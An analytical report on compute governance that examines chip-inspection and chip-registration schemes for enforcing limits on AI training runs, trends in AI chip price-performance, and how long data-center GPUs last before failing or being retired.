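An owner can hide a forbidden run only if inspectors miss every chip used in it. If the run used a fraction x of the owner's chips, inspectors who check s chips at random miss all of them with probability (1 − x)^s. Cutting that chance to 10% takes about 2.3/x inspections. At the snapshot rate Shavit assumes, one every ten days on average, an owner would need about 2.4 inspections a year for each run of the forbidden size that its whole fleet could complete in a year. An owner of 100,000 H100s would face about 3,000 inspections a year under a rule on runs the size of Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model trained with 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

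Shavit imagined a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10²⁵ operations. Catching a violation would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

If the aim were to govern a fixed capability, 232 inspectors would soon be too few. The number of inspections needed rises with the world's total compute and falls as the limit on the size of a training run rises. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the limit has to shrink threefold a year to offset better algorithms, the number of inspections grows 7.5-fold a year, and about 13,000 inspectors are needed after two years. If the limit instead follows the frontier and rises fivefold a year, the number of inspections halves each year.

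The scheme only partly covers chips already sold. Shavit acknowledges that many of them lack the necessary security features, and that governments may be unable to upgrade or even find them. He suggests that their importance "may gradually decrease with Moore's Law", the long trend towards denser and cheaper chips. This dilution argument holds for the frontier but not for a fixed capability. Inspectors also cannot rule out training runs small enough to be done on untracked chips.

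Nobody has a proven way to tell a genuine training record from a clever forgery, and the firmware can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

### Gathering chips into monitored sites

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that old chips will still matter as new ones are built, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Their draft agreement would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* adds a ban on post-training, the further training of a finished model, above 10²³ operations.

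Governments would have to find and monitor every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025). The deadlines for doing so roughly follow how long a group of each size would need to complete a forbidden run.

| Chips in the group (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
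| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

To find the chips, governments would combine compulsory reporting with sales records, satellite images, electricity data and interviews with technicians. Inspectors might even visit aluminium smelters, which use about as much power as a large data center, to check that nobody has converted one into a data center. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centers could go on running existing models under supervision, while smaller groups of chips would move to secure sites that their owners use remotely. The coalition could start far more quickly this way than with off-switches. Most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, so it could cover most of the world's compute within days if governments had already been tracking the big sites.

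A similar text appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence with current methods would cause human extinction. The text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is an illustration by people who say they aren't policymakers. According to the notes to its *Article V*, gathering chips in central sites is the only feasible option at present short of destroying them. Sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but it is uncertain whether sites with 1,000 are, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Some chips might not need to stay in central sites permanently if they could be monitored securely. By the notes' estimates, engineers would need two to five years to develop secure monitoring features and another one to two years to add them to existing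 chips, provided governments were already tracking those chips.

The 16-chip limit also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a single H100 could do the work of 16 after two and a half years. At 1.35 times a year, that would take nine years. Scher and colleagues assume the faster rate, so they want to restrict research into better AI algorithms, though they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

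### What these schemes would cost

Shavit's scheme is cheaper, but it still takes computing time for snapshots and checks, and storage for the training records. He thinks owners would accept a cost of 1% of their spending on training compute much more readily than 20%. Owners would also want to protect their trade secrets, so he proposes that inspectors check the records on a neutral set of disconnected chips that both sides trust.

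The MIRI agreement would require far greater sacrifices. The released models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would rule out training runs of a size that companies have already completed. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and end America's lead. It could also expose sensitive information. Article VII in *If Anyone Builds It* provides for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of an owner's work at the agency's facility.

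Such powers could help an authoritarian government, especially because states would also track AI researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That reply is persuasive only to someone who already thinks superintelligence is likely and close. Anyone who doubts it sees a definite loss of privacy and commercial freedom in exchange for protection against something that may not happen. Even supporters object to policing people's personal computers, which Shavit calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds" and Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable. Yet fast algorithmic progress would eventually make home computers matter.

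Hidden chips are a problem whatever their market value. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have been smuggled into China. Even 100,000, linked in one cluster, could complete a forbidden training run in under three hours. The researchers admit that leaving chips intact would let a country that broke the agreement move quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but Scher and colleagues prefer to preserve safe uses and think strong monitoring would be enough.

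*Article VI* of If Anyone Builds It discusses banning all new production of AI chips if governments can't monitor factories and prevent smuggling. A ban would reduce the risk of chips being diverted, but it would also forgo whatever good the new chips could have done. Governments would still need to inspect chip factories and monitor existing chips.

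## How fast new chips improve, and whether the pace is slowing

The faster new chips improve, the further a sales ban sets a buyer back and the sooner unregulated old chips stop mattering for frontier AI. Researchers measure improvement per chip, per dollar and per watt, and the rates differ considerably.

### Rates per chip, per dollar and per watt

The longest single series, from MIT, is in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which tracks Nvidia's data-center chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 using the same number format throughout. The table compares its results with Epoch AI's.

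| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip (Epoch AI) | since 2015 | 60% | 1.5 years |
| Speed per chip, 16-bit (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | up to 2025 | 62% | 1.43 years |
| Speed per chip, 32-bit (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | up to 2025 | 51% | 1.67 years |
| Speed per dollar, by chip generation (Epoch AI) | since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years |
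| Speed per dollar, by what buyers spent (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Speed per watt (Epoch AI) | not stated | 40% | 2.7 years |

The close match in the first two rows is a little misleading, because the result depends on which chips a researcher counts. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that some earlier studies covered many vendors and included chips that few people use. Those studies found 16-bit growth 26 to 37 percentage points slower than theirs, which would put it at roughly 25% to 36% a year.

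Chip release prices doubled about every five years, so computation became cheaper more slowly than chips became faster. The two rates of improvement per dollar lead to quite different conclusions about production control. After three years, a developer confined to today's design would pay 3.3 times as much as its rivals for the same computation at the faster rate, and 2.3 times as much at the slower one.

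The 49% figure has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, but this range understates the uncertainty because Epoch AI fitted a curve to only twelve quarters, which contain essentially one change of chip generation. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent mostly on Hopper chips, then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Blackwell. The 2.5-year doubling time is based on several generations, so it is the better guide to the next few years.

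The same data show that in the first quarter of 2025 alone, buyers spent $4.4 billion on the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, even though it gave about a third of the H100's peak performance per dollar.

Epoch AI gives two inconsistent figures for growth in energy efficiency. One is 40% a year, which would double efficiency in 2.1 years, and the other is a doubling every 2.7 years, which is 29% a year. Its own example is closer to the slower rate, since the 2024 B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the 2020 A100, or 32% growth a year. That is also close to the 34% a year for whole supercomputers.

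The measured gain in efficiency depends on which version of a chip is compared. The A100 also comes as a 250-watt card that does 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 2.5 trillion per watt. A B200 running at about 1,000 watts does about 4.5 trillion per watt, only 1.8 times as much. Owners can often make a chip more efficient by running it at lower power, but they then need more chips to do the same work.

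### From the P100 to the H100

Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar rose seventeenfold from the P100 to the H100 rests on release prices of $5,700 and $34,000 and a hundredfold gain in speed per chip. The hundredfold figure seems to compare the P100's 16-bit speed, about 20 trillion operations per second, with the H100's 8-bit speed, about 2,000 trillion. The H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so comparing both chips in 16 bits gives a fiftyfold gain per chip and about an eightfold gain per dollar.

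The price matters just as much. Epoch AI estimates that a typical H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. At the 2025 price, adjusted for inflation, the H100 is again far ahead.

| Operations counted | H100 price | H100's gain per dollar over the P100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on the P100, 8-bit on the H100 | $34,000 at release | 17 times |
| 16-bit on both | $34,000 at release | about 8 times |
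| Speed multiplied by number of bits | $26,000 in 2025, inflation removed | about 16 times |

Each of these measures is valid. Keeping the format fixed shows how much the hardware improved, while a developer whose model runs well in 8 bits does get twice the work from the same chip. But extending the mixed figure into the future is a mistake, because that would only work if formats could go on shrinking. Del Sozzo and colleagues make this objection to Huang's law, a popular rule of thumb named after Nvidia's chief executive. It compares 16-bit speeds on early chips with 4-bit speeds on later ones, and they find that it gives nearly double their own rate of progress.

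Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), by contrast, probably understates what AI developers have gained, because it counts only 32-bit operations and modern training typically uses lower precision.

Price also reflects how much profit a seller can take. Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times the H100's peak performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data, but Google buys the chip at its manufacturing partners' price, while Nvidia's customers pay a price that includes Nvidia's profit. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's lead in performance. If competition cut Nvidia's margin, performance per dollar would jump without any advance in engineering, and a shortage could reduce it.

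### Where the gains came from, and what is left

**Transistor density.** *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, contains estimates of what each process node offers compared with 12 nanometres.

| | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a wafer | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Area of the same circuit | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
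| Power | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Moving from 5 to 3 nanometres shrinks a circuit by more than a third, but each transistor costs only 4% less and uses no less power. On these numbers, newer factories will keep fitting more onto a chip without making computation much cheaper.

The table's 3-nanometre column is a forecast, since its sources are a 2017 paper on scaling down to 7 nanometres and a 2019 news article about Apple's processors. It also fits badly with the rest of the table, because multiplying wafer price by area gives a fall in cost of about 21% from 5 to 3 nanometres. Savings are probably shrinking, since Khan and Mann also found hardly any between 7 and 5 nanometres in their cost model for CSET, but the description of cost as "nearly flat" from 5 to 3 nanometres is less certain than it looks.

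**Chip design.** Ordinary arithmetic units do one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, which multiply two small grids of numbers at once and do 64 multiply-and-add steps per tick. Later versions take larger grids. Nvidia has also given lower priority to the 64-bit units that scientists use but AI doesn't need. A chip designed purely for AI could still do the same work as a GPU with about half the memory traffic and 1.7 times less silicon, by the estimates in *Defying Moore*, but designers can make those savings only once.

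Halving the number of bits used to store each number roughly doubles a chip's throughput, so going from 32 bits to 4 can raise it up to eightfold. Nvidia added 16-bit hardware to its chips in 2016 and 4-bit hardware in 2024. Epoch AI thinks developers had taken most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025 and have little or no room to go further. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and a 2-bit number only 4.

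Memory size and bandwidth have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over a decade, that makes memory about 8 times larger and faster, while 16-bit arithmetic becomes about 130 times faster, so chips spend more of their time waiting for data. More recently, memory has kept pace. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, the H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second and the B200, two years later, reads 8 trillion, or 2.4 times as much. Nvidia has also connected 72 chips in a rack with fast links so that they can work on one large model together. Memory and links can still improve a lot, but all of these improvements cost money.

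### The case for a slowdown

Much of the speedup from the H100 to the B200, a Blackwell chip, comes from extra silicon. The B200 does 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which is about 2.25 times the H100's speed if each operation is weighted by its number of bits. But the B200 has two pieces of silicon and the H100 has one, so each piece is only about 12% faster than an H100, two years later.

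Nvidia had little choice but to build Blackwell by joining pieces of silicon. Lithography machines can print only about 830 square millimetres at a time, and the H100 already fills that area. Blackwell also stayed on Hopper's manufacturing process, so Nvidia could not gain performance by packing transistors more densely. Nvidia can keep joining more pieces, but each one needs additional wafer area and electricity, so this raises performance per chip much more than performance per dollar.

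Memory may also get more expensive. Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025, when demand from AI also pushed up memory prices for phones, cars and game consoles. If developers need memory more than processing power and memory prices rise, a chip's specifications can improve while its owner's cost per answer barely changes.

The argument so far is about diminishing returns and doesn't depend on chips reaching a physical limit. Forecasts of such a limit are harder to use. A 2019 study by Fuchs and Wentzlaff tried to find the limits of specialised chips, but according to *Defying Moore* it doesn't concretely address deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. New approaches, such as analog chips or chips that calculate inside their memory, could also change where the limit lies.

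Blackwell is only one generation, and an unusual one. Nvidia stayed on the same manufacturing process, so we should expect a weak gain per piece of silicon. The test of whether the pace is slowing will come when Nvidia changes process and can no longer switch to lower-precision number formats.

### Could a 12-nanometre chip match a 5-nanometre one?

If newer factories improve chips less than people assume, controls that keep a rival out of them will also achieve less. *Defying Moore* tests this in two steps. It uses 12 nanometres because American restrictions on China begin at roughly that point.

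They began by estimating how much the factory alone contributes. Their model divides a chip's working time into arithmetic, reading from memory, and waiting on operations that are hard to speed up. For a language model the shares are about 64%, 26% and 10%. Moving the same design from 12 to 3 nanometres makes the arithmetic 14.5 times faster and the waiting about 2.6 times shorter, and does nothing for memory:

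0.64 / 14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10 / 2.6 ≈ 0.34

The job runs 2.9 times as fast. Traditionally, three generations of manufacturing technology would be expected to make it 8 times as fast. Even if arithmetic were infinitely fast, the gain could not exceed 3.8 times, because reading from memory alone takes 26% of the original time. The gain from 12 to 5 nanometres is 2.6 times.

As a check, they used the model to predict how much faster the A100 would be than the older V100. It predicted 2.3 times for BERT, an early language model, and the measured gain was 2.1 times. Its predictions were less accurate for an image-recognition model and a recommendation system, but it overestimated the gain from newer hardware in both cases, which supports their point.

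They then designed an AI chip called Galileo on paper, at 12 nanometres, and simulated it on a standard set of AI tasks.

| | Smaller Galileo against the A100 (7 nm) | Larger Galileo against the H100 (5 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in training | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Speed in inference | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Energy efficiency in training | 6 times | 3 times |
| Memory on the chip | 16 GB against 40 GB | 32 GB against 80 GB |

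There are good reasons to discount these results. Nobody has built Galileo, and a simulated chip isn't held back by immature software, which the article treats as a significant hurdle for new designs. The larger version is slower than the H100 at training BERT, the task in the set closest to a modern language model. It also had to match only the specifications of a 350-watt H100, which has about three-quarters of the peak speed of the H100 in large data centers. And the architects simulated one chip at a time, while a frontier training run depends on tens of thousands of linked chips, where 32 gigabytes of memory per chip would be a serious handicap.

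Galileo beats Nvidia's chips because its design is better suited to AI, and a company with access to 5-nanometre factories can use the same ideas. Galileo's design therefore closes the gap with today's GPUs, but not with specialised chips from better factories, such as Google's TPUs.

Still, a ceiling of 2.6 to 2.9 times is far below the tenfold figure that CSET gave for old factories. A country stuck at 12 nanometres could in principle make up the difference with about three times as many chips and more than twice the electricity. That is expensive but possible for a state, so controlling leading factories would raise its costs heavily without stopping it. Controlling memory is probably more effective, since memory limits chips from every factory. The United States and its allies already control exports of high-bandwidth memory.

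This argument barely affects sales licences, because they act on the finished chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that American rules left a 23.6-fold gap between the best restricted chip and the best unrestricted one, and that the loosening proposed around the start of 2026 would cut it to 3.54-fold. At their rate of 16-bit progress, the gap would shrink from about six and a half years to about two and a half. If the rate of hardware progress halved, a rival would need about five years to close the smaller gap with its own designs.

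### The case against a slowdown

All the evidence for a slowdown concerns arithmetic performance, which may be the wrong thing to measure. AI agents work with long histories, and for each new word the chip must read stored results from everything before it. The number of agents a chip can serve therefore depends heavily on how much data it can hold in memory and how fast it can move that data. SemiAnalysis calls this a systems problem, because the stored results often have to move between chips or into slower memory.

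Li (2026) proposed a new unit for this reason in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The unit, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, estimates how many agent requests a chip could serve at once. In the standard workload, each request adds about 1,000 new tokens (words or parts of words) to a stored history of 262,000, according to a Russian-language summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On this index, one GB300 equals eight H200s.

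In the index, agentic capacity grows 4.6-fold a year (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while raw 8-bit compute grows 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips. Agent capacity per unit of compute grows about 1.8-fold a year, and this gain comes from better-balanced hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of the raw compute and 73% of the agent capacity.

The index measures theoretical performance. When Li checked it against Kimi K3, a large open model, the GB300 reached about half of the predicted throughput. If the H200 falls short by less, the true ratio between them is below eight. Epoch AI also does not expect a jump that large to recur. On the same index, Nvidia's next chip, the VR200 (a Rubin chip), scores about 2.2 times as high as the GB300. That gain is smaller, but it does not indicate a slowdown, because the two chips are only about a year apart.

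Nvidia's own claims are much larger. It says its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 on a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Nvidia (2026) also claims that Rubin leads on MLPerf Endpoints, a new industry benchmark for agent work. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* gives details of Nvidia's announcement, including results that the benchmark's organisers have not yet confirmed.

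| Comparison | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 over H200, agents served per chip | 8 times | Epoch AI's model |
| GB300 over H200, agents per megawatt | up to 20 times | Nvidia |
| GB300 over H200, tokens per megawatt with requests of fixed length | up to 40 times | Nvidia |
| VR200 over GB300, agents served per chip | 2.2 times | Epoch AI's model |
| VR200 over GB300, agent throughput per watt | more than 10 times | Nvidia, unconfirmed |
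| VR200 over GB300, training speed per chip | up to 2 times | Nvidia |

The 40-fold figure comes from a test that Nvidia describes as less representative than it used to be. The tenfold figure for Rubin is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's 2.2, since a chip that does 2.2 times the work would have to draw less than a quarter of the power to be tenfold better. The two figures probably measure different things. Nvidia compares the systems at the same response speed, and an older system can look very poor at a speed it barely reaches. The training result, up to twofold, is close to Epoch AI's estimate and doesn't depend on the choice of response speed, so about twofold per generation is the most reliable figure for now.

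Software updates complicate these comparisons because they also make existing chips faster. In the latest round of MLPerf training tests, Nvidia's results rose by 20% to 85% on unchanged hardware and AMD's by about 20%, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. The largest of these gains is almost as much as a new chip generation provides. Comparing a new chip's score today with an old chip's score from last year therefore overstates the hardware improvement, because it leaves out gains the old chip could have made through free software updates.

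### A measurement that would settle it

Both camps disagree mainly about what to count, so they could agree on a test that measures the cost of doing the same job on the GB300, Rubin and Rubin's successor. Each chip would run the same model at the same response speed with the latest software, so that software gains aren't counted as hardware gains. The cost would have to cover the whole rack, because Epoch AI's prices cover only the chip and much of the recent gain comes from links and memory outside the arithmetic units.

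Rubin's successor should be on sale by about 2028, three years after the GB300. If work per dollar has risen 3.4 times by then, it is still doubling every 1.7 years, as it has recently. A rise of about 2.3 times would match the long-run trend. A rise of 1.7 times or less would mean the doubling time had stretched to at least four years. A developer confined to GB300s would then pay less than double what its rivals pay for the same work, which many could afford. Old chips would also stay profitable for longer.

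The test needs at least two workloads, a training run and a long agent task, because the results may differ. Training depends more on arithmetic, where the easy gains are mostly gone, while agents depend more on memory and links between chips, which designers still have room to improve. A chip from 2025 could therefore be poor at serving agents in 2028 but still reasonable for training a model.

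## How long chips physically last

Every published count of failures suggests that AI chips last longer than the one to three years press reports often give, though the counts for recent chips cover only short periods. The press figure comes from a single remark by an unnamed person. If it were right, most of the chips not covered by a rule on new production would soon break on their own and could no longer train models or serve agents.

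### Where the one-to-three-year claim comes from

BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* is typical in claiming that data-center GPUs last one to three years under heavy use and five at most under lighter use. It credits a post on X by an account called Tech Fund. Sean Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the three-year figure to an October 2024 post in which Tech Fund, an anonymous investor, quotes an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google. The architect said of chips under constant heavy use, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most."

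Goedecke suspects that the quote came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions, because some similar screenshots on the account did. People in such interviews have an incentive to sound confident, even on matters they don't know well. He can't prove the connection, but the quote is weak evidence either way. The architect gave no number of chips and no failure rate, and somebody who knew how often Google's chips break would probably have given figures.

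BGR's article also quotes Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, who says the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are still fully utilised. Vahdat is a better source because he is named and works on the hardware, but he was describing only the chips that survived, as Nvidia's Colette Kress was when she spoke about old A100s. The head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. His claim covers the whole A100 fleet, but a server can stay in service while technicians replace the chips inside it.

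### Titan's 18,688 GPUs

A better test is to divide the number of failures by the total time the chips ran. If chips fail at a constant rate and last three years on average, about 28% of those still working fail each year.

The longest published record is from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL). It started work in 2012 and, according to HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019), closed on 1 August 2019. Titan had 18,688 Nvidia K20-series GPUs, which are several generations older than the A100. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation, where a GPU-year is one GPU in service for one year.

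ORNL had to rework the GPUs three times, twice because of their mechanical assembly and once because of their circuit boards. ORNL's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a summary of the study, attributes the failures from 2016 onwards to silver sulfide corrosion in a resistor on the board. The corrosion caused double-bit errors, in which two bits of a stored value flip and the chip can detect the damage but not repair it. It also caused off-the-bus failures, in which the host computer loses its connection to the GPU.

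*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) separates the GPUs that ORNL installed before 2016 from the later ones because the two batches failed for different reasons. Only a few of the later GPUs failed. The table covers the 19,319 GPUs in the earlier batch.

| First recorded failure | GPUs | Share |
|---|---|---|
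| Double-bit error | 3,093 | 16% |
| Off the bus | 1,127 | 6% |
| None | 15,099 | 78% |

Off-the-bus failures and an early group of double-bit errors both clustered at around 3.5 years of service, and another group of double-bit errors came later. Cold air entered each cabinet from below, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, shows that GPUs in the top cage survived less well than those in the bottom one.

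### Two readings of the same study

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that computing capacity disappears at a rate of 0.3 a year. At that rate, 41% of chips would be left after three years. The figure comes from the Titan supercomputer, whose GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, according to *GATE*. One divided by 2.8 is 0.36, which *GATE* gives as roughly 0.3.

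A failure rate of 0.3 a year can't be right for Titan as a whole, because its 100,000 GPU-years would then have produced about 30,000 failures. Min and colleagues count 4,220 in the earlier batch and only a few in the later one, or about 4% a year. GATE also reports that GPUs installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years, which is impossible because Titan shut down in August 2019.

The 2.8 years may be closer to the time a GPU spent in the machine than to the time it took to fail. ORNL used more than 30,000 GPUs over Titan's life, so each was in service for a little over three years on average. It installed at least 10,700 GPUs from 2016 onwards, more than twice the number of recorded failures, so it apparently replaced several thousand working GPUs as a precaution. Even if every replacement counts as a loss, the rate is only about 11% a year. The data come closest to supporting GATE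 for the earlier batch during the wave of failures at around 3.5 years, especially in the hot upper cages. A model of the world's AI chips shouldn't apply the failure rate from that wave to every chip in every year.

Goedecke looked at the other extreme, the bottom cage, where the survival curves show more than 95% of GPUs still working after three years. This kind of curve counts each GPU only until it fails or is removed. For example, suppose 10 of 100 GPUs fail in the first year, technicians then remove 40 working ones, and 5 of the remaining 50 fail in the second year. Two-year survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The method overestimates survival if technicians removed the GPUs they thought most likely to fail, which may have happened on Titan.

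Goedecke's figure is also a best case because it covers only the bottom cage, which held the best-cooled third of the GPUs, and stops at three years, just before failures peaked. By six years, survival in that cage was still above 90% in the two best positions but only a little over 60% in the worst. His reading shows that a well-cooled GPU can work for far longer than three years, which is enough for his argument against the Google architect. For the whole machine, an average failure rate of 4% a year is the better figure, and a bad resistor accounts for much of it.

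### Summit and Delta

Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, Summit, had about 27,700 Nvidia V100s. Chris Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Oak Ridge kept them more than 80% busy for five and a half years and that only 0.4% had a double-bit error, compared with 16% of Titan's earlier batch. Both machines ran heavy scientific work for years, so the fortyfold difference suggests that something other than hard use broke Titan's GPUs. The 0.4% leaves out every other kind of fault, so it isn't a replacement rate. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, a study of Summit, also finds double-bit errors rare, though each one ends the running job. Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge ever had to buy a second set of V100s.

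The best replacement counts for modern AI chips are from Delta, a system at the University of Illinois. Zeoli reports that Delta's operators physically replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days and two of 608 H100s over 146 days, which is 0.36% a year for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100 and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100, so these counts are too small to show that H100s break twice as often.

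*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) uses 855 days of Delta's logs, from January 2022 to May 2024, to explain why chips that seldom need replacing can still cause a lot of trouble. When an A100 or H100 finds an uncorrectable memory error, it can swap the damaged row for a spare and keep working after a reset. Operators replace a GPU when these repairs fail repeatedly. Outside the memory, the weakest part was a small control processor, whose errors nearly always left the GPU unusable until someone restarted the server. One such recovery took 23 hours before the server returned to service.

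On average, each server was available 99.5% of the time, which means about seven minutes of downtime a day. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large system would need 5% to 20% more GPUs than the job requires to make up for this downtime. So owners of unreliable chips mainly lose time and need spare capacity.

Delta is a weak test of the Google architect's claim, which was about constant heavy use. Its A100s were busy only about 51% of the time, and its H100s, which were still new, about 20%.

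### Meta's interruptions

Meta did run its chips hard. While it was training its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s, unplanned faults stopped the job 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Zeoli, who takes the counts from Meta's paper, attributes 148 of the stoppages to faulty GPUs and 72 to their high-bandwidth memory. The 9% annual failure rate that people often quote for AI chips comes from those two numbers:

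(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

The arithmetic is right, but it gives interruptions per chip per year. Thousands of chips work in step on a training run, so a fault in one stops the whole job, even if that chip is fine after a restart. The same chip can stop the job several times. Meta had 220 GPU-related stoppages in those 54 days, but at Delta's H100 rate it would have replaced about 20 chips.

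Even if each of the 220 stoppages had destroyed a chip, a loss of 9% a year would leave three-quarters of the H100s working after three years. So the figure people cite to show that AI chips die young contradicts the three-year limit even when it is misread this way.

| System and chip | Length of record | What was counted | Rate per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, K20 series | about 6 years | first failures | about 4% |
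| Summit, V100 | 5.5 years | chips with a double-bit error | under 0.1% |
| Delta, A100 | 895 days | replacements | 0.36% |
| Delta, H100 | 146 days | replacements | 0.82% |
| Meta, H100 | 54 days | GPU-related interruptions | 9% |

The length of the record matters as much as the failure rate, because chips may fail more often as they age. If researchers had stopped tracking Titan after 895 days, they would have missed the wave of failures a year later. Only the Titan and Summit records are long enough to reveal such a problem, which appeared in Titan's but not in Summit's.

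### Why owners stop using chips

Owners' habits are also evidence, since they wouldn't plan on long service if their chips kept breaking. At Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, GPUs do intensive computing for five to six years, in use 85% to 94% of the time, and then move to lighter work for several more. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) describes this practice and uses it to spread the emissions from making the machine's H100s over ten years. That lifespan is an assumption for the H100s, since Jean Zay installed them only in 2024.

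Cloud companies have also kept chips for much longer than three years. Zeoli lists when they stopped renting out three older designs and when Nvidia stopped supporting one of them in CUDA, the software programmers use to run work on its chips.

| Chip | What happened | Age of the design |
|---|---|---|
| K80 | Google and Microsoft withdrew it from their clouds | about 7 years |
| V100 | Nvidia dropped it from new versions of CUDA, August 2025 | 8 years |
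| V100 | Microsoft withdrew it, September 2025 | 8 years |
| P100 | Google withdrew it, September 2026 | about 10 years |

Zeoli counts nine years for the P100, but Nvidia released it in 2016. As with CoreWeave's A100s, these ages are for the designs, so individual chips may be younger. According to Zeoli, none of the withdrawals happened because the chips had stopped working.

A chip's service can end in three ways. **Failure** removes the chip from the installed stock for good. After **the end of software support**, the chip still works with an older version of CUDA, but new AI programs may not run on it. **Replacement by choice** happens when the owner would rather use the space, power and staff for something newer. According to Goedecke, ORNL closed Titan for this reason, although the machine could have kept running. A chip that one owner replaces may go on working for another, so a cloud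 company's withdrawal date is a poor guide to how many chips remain in the world.

### What nobody knows yet

The two long records cover chips that predate the current AI boom. No public study has followed the H100 or any Blackwell chip for even half as long as Summit ran. Blackwell chips also draw much more power than the A100 and pack more silicon and memory into one package. The hotter GPUs on Titan failed sooner.

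It's unclear whether that lesson carries over to newer chips. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) looked at three clusters with GPUs of the A100's generation and found no strong link between memory errors and temperature, power or utilisation. But it covers memory errors, and a chip can wear out in other ways. Many recent systems also use liquid cooling, which may keep a Blackwell chip cooler than Titan's fans kept the GPUs in its top cage. On the other hand, a new design could have a defect like the bad resistor in ORNL's GPUs, which took years to show up.

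Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta run far more chips than any university and must know how many they replace, but their executives have commented on old chips without giving counts. Titan's failures clustered at about three and a half years, an age that H100s which entered service in 2023 reach between mid-2026 and mid-2027. The owners of those H100s will be the first to learn whether they have a similar problem.

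## What older chips earn and when owners retire them

AI chips seldom break, so most are retired because their owners decide to switch them off. An owner who thinks only about money keeps a chip as long as its rent exceeds its cash operating cost, regardless of its purchase price. The same rule applies to a company that uses its own chips, except that it compares the operating cost with what it would pay to rent similar chips.

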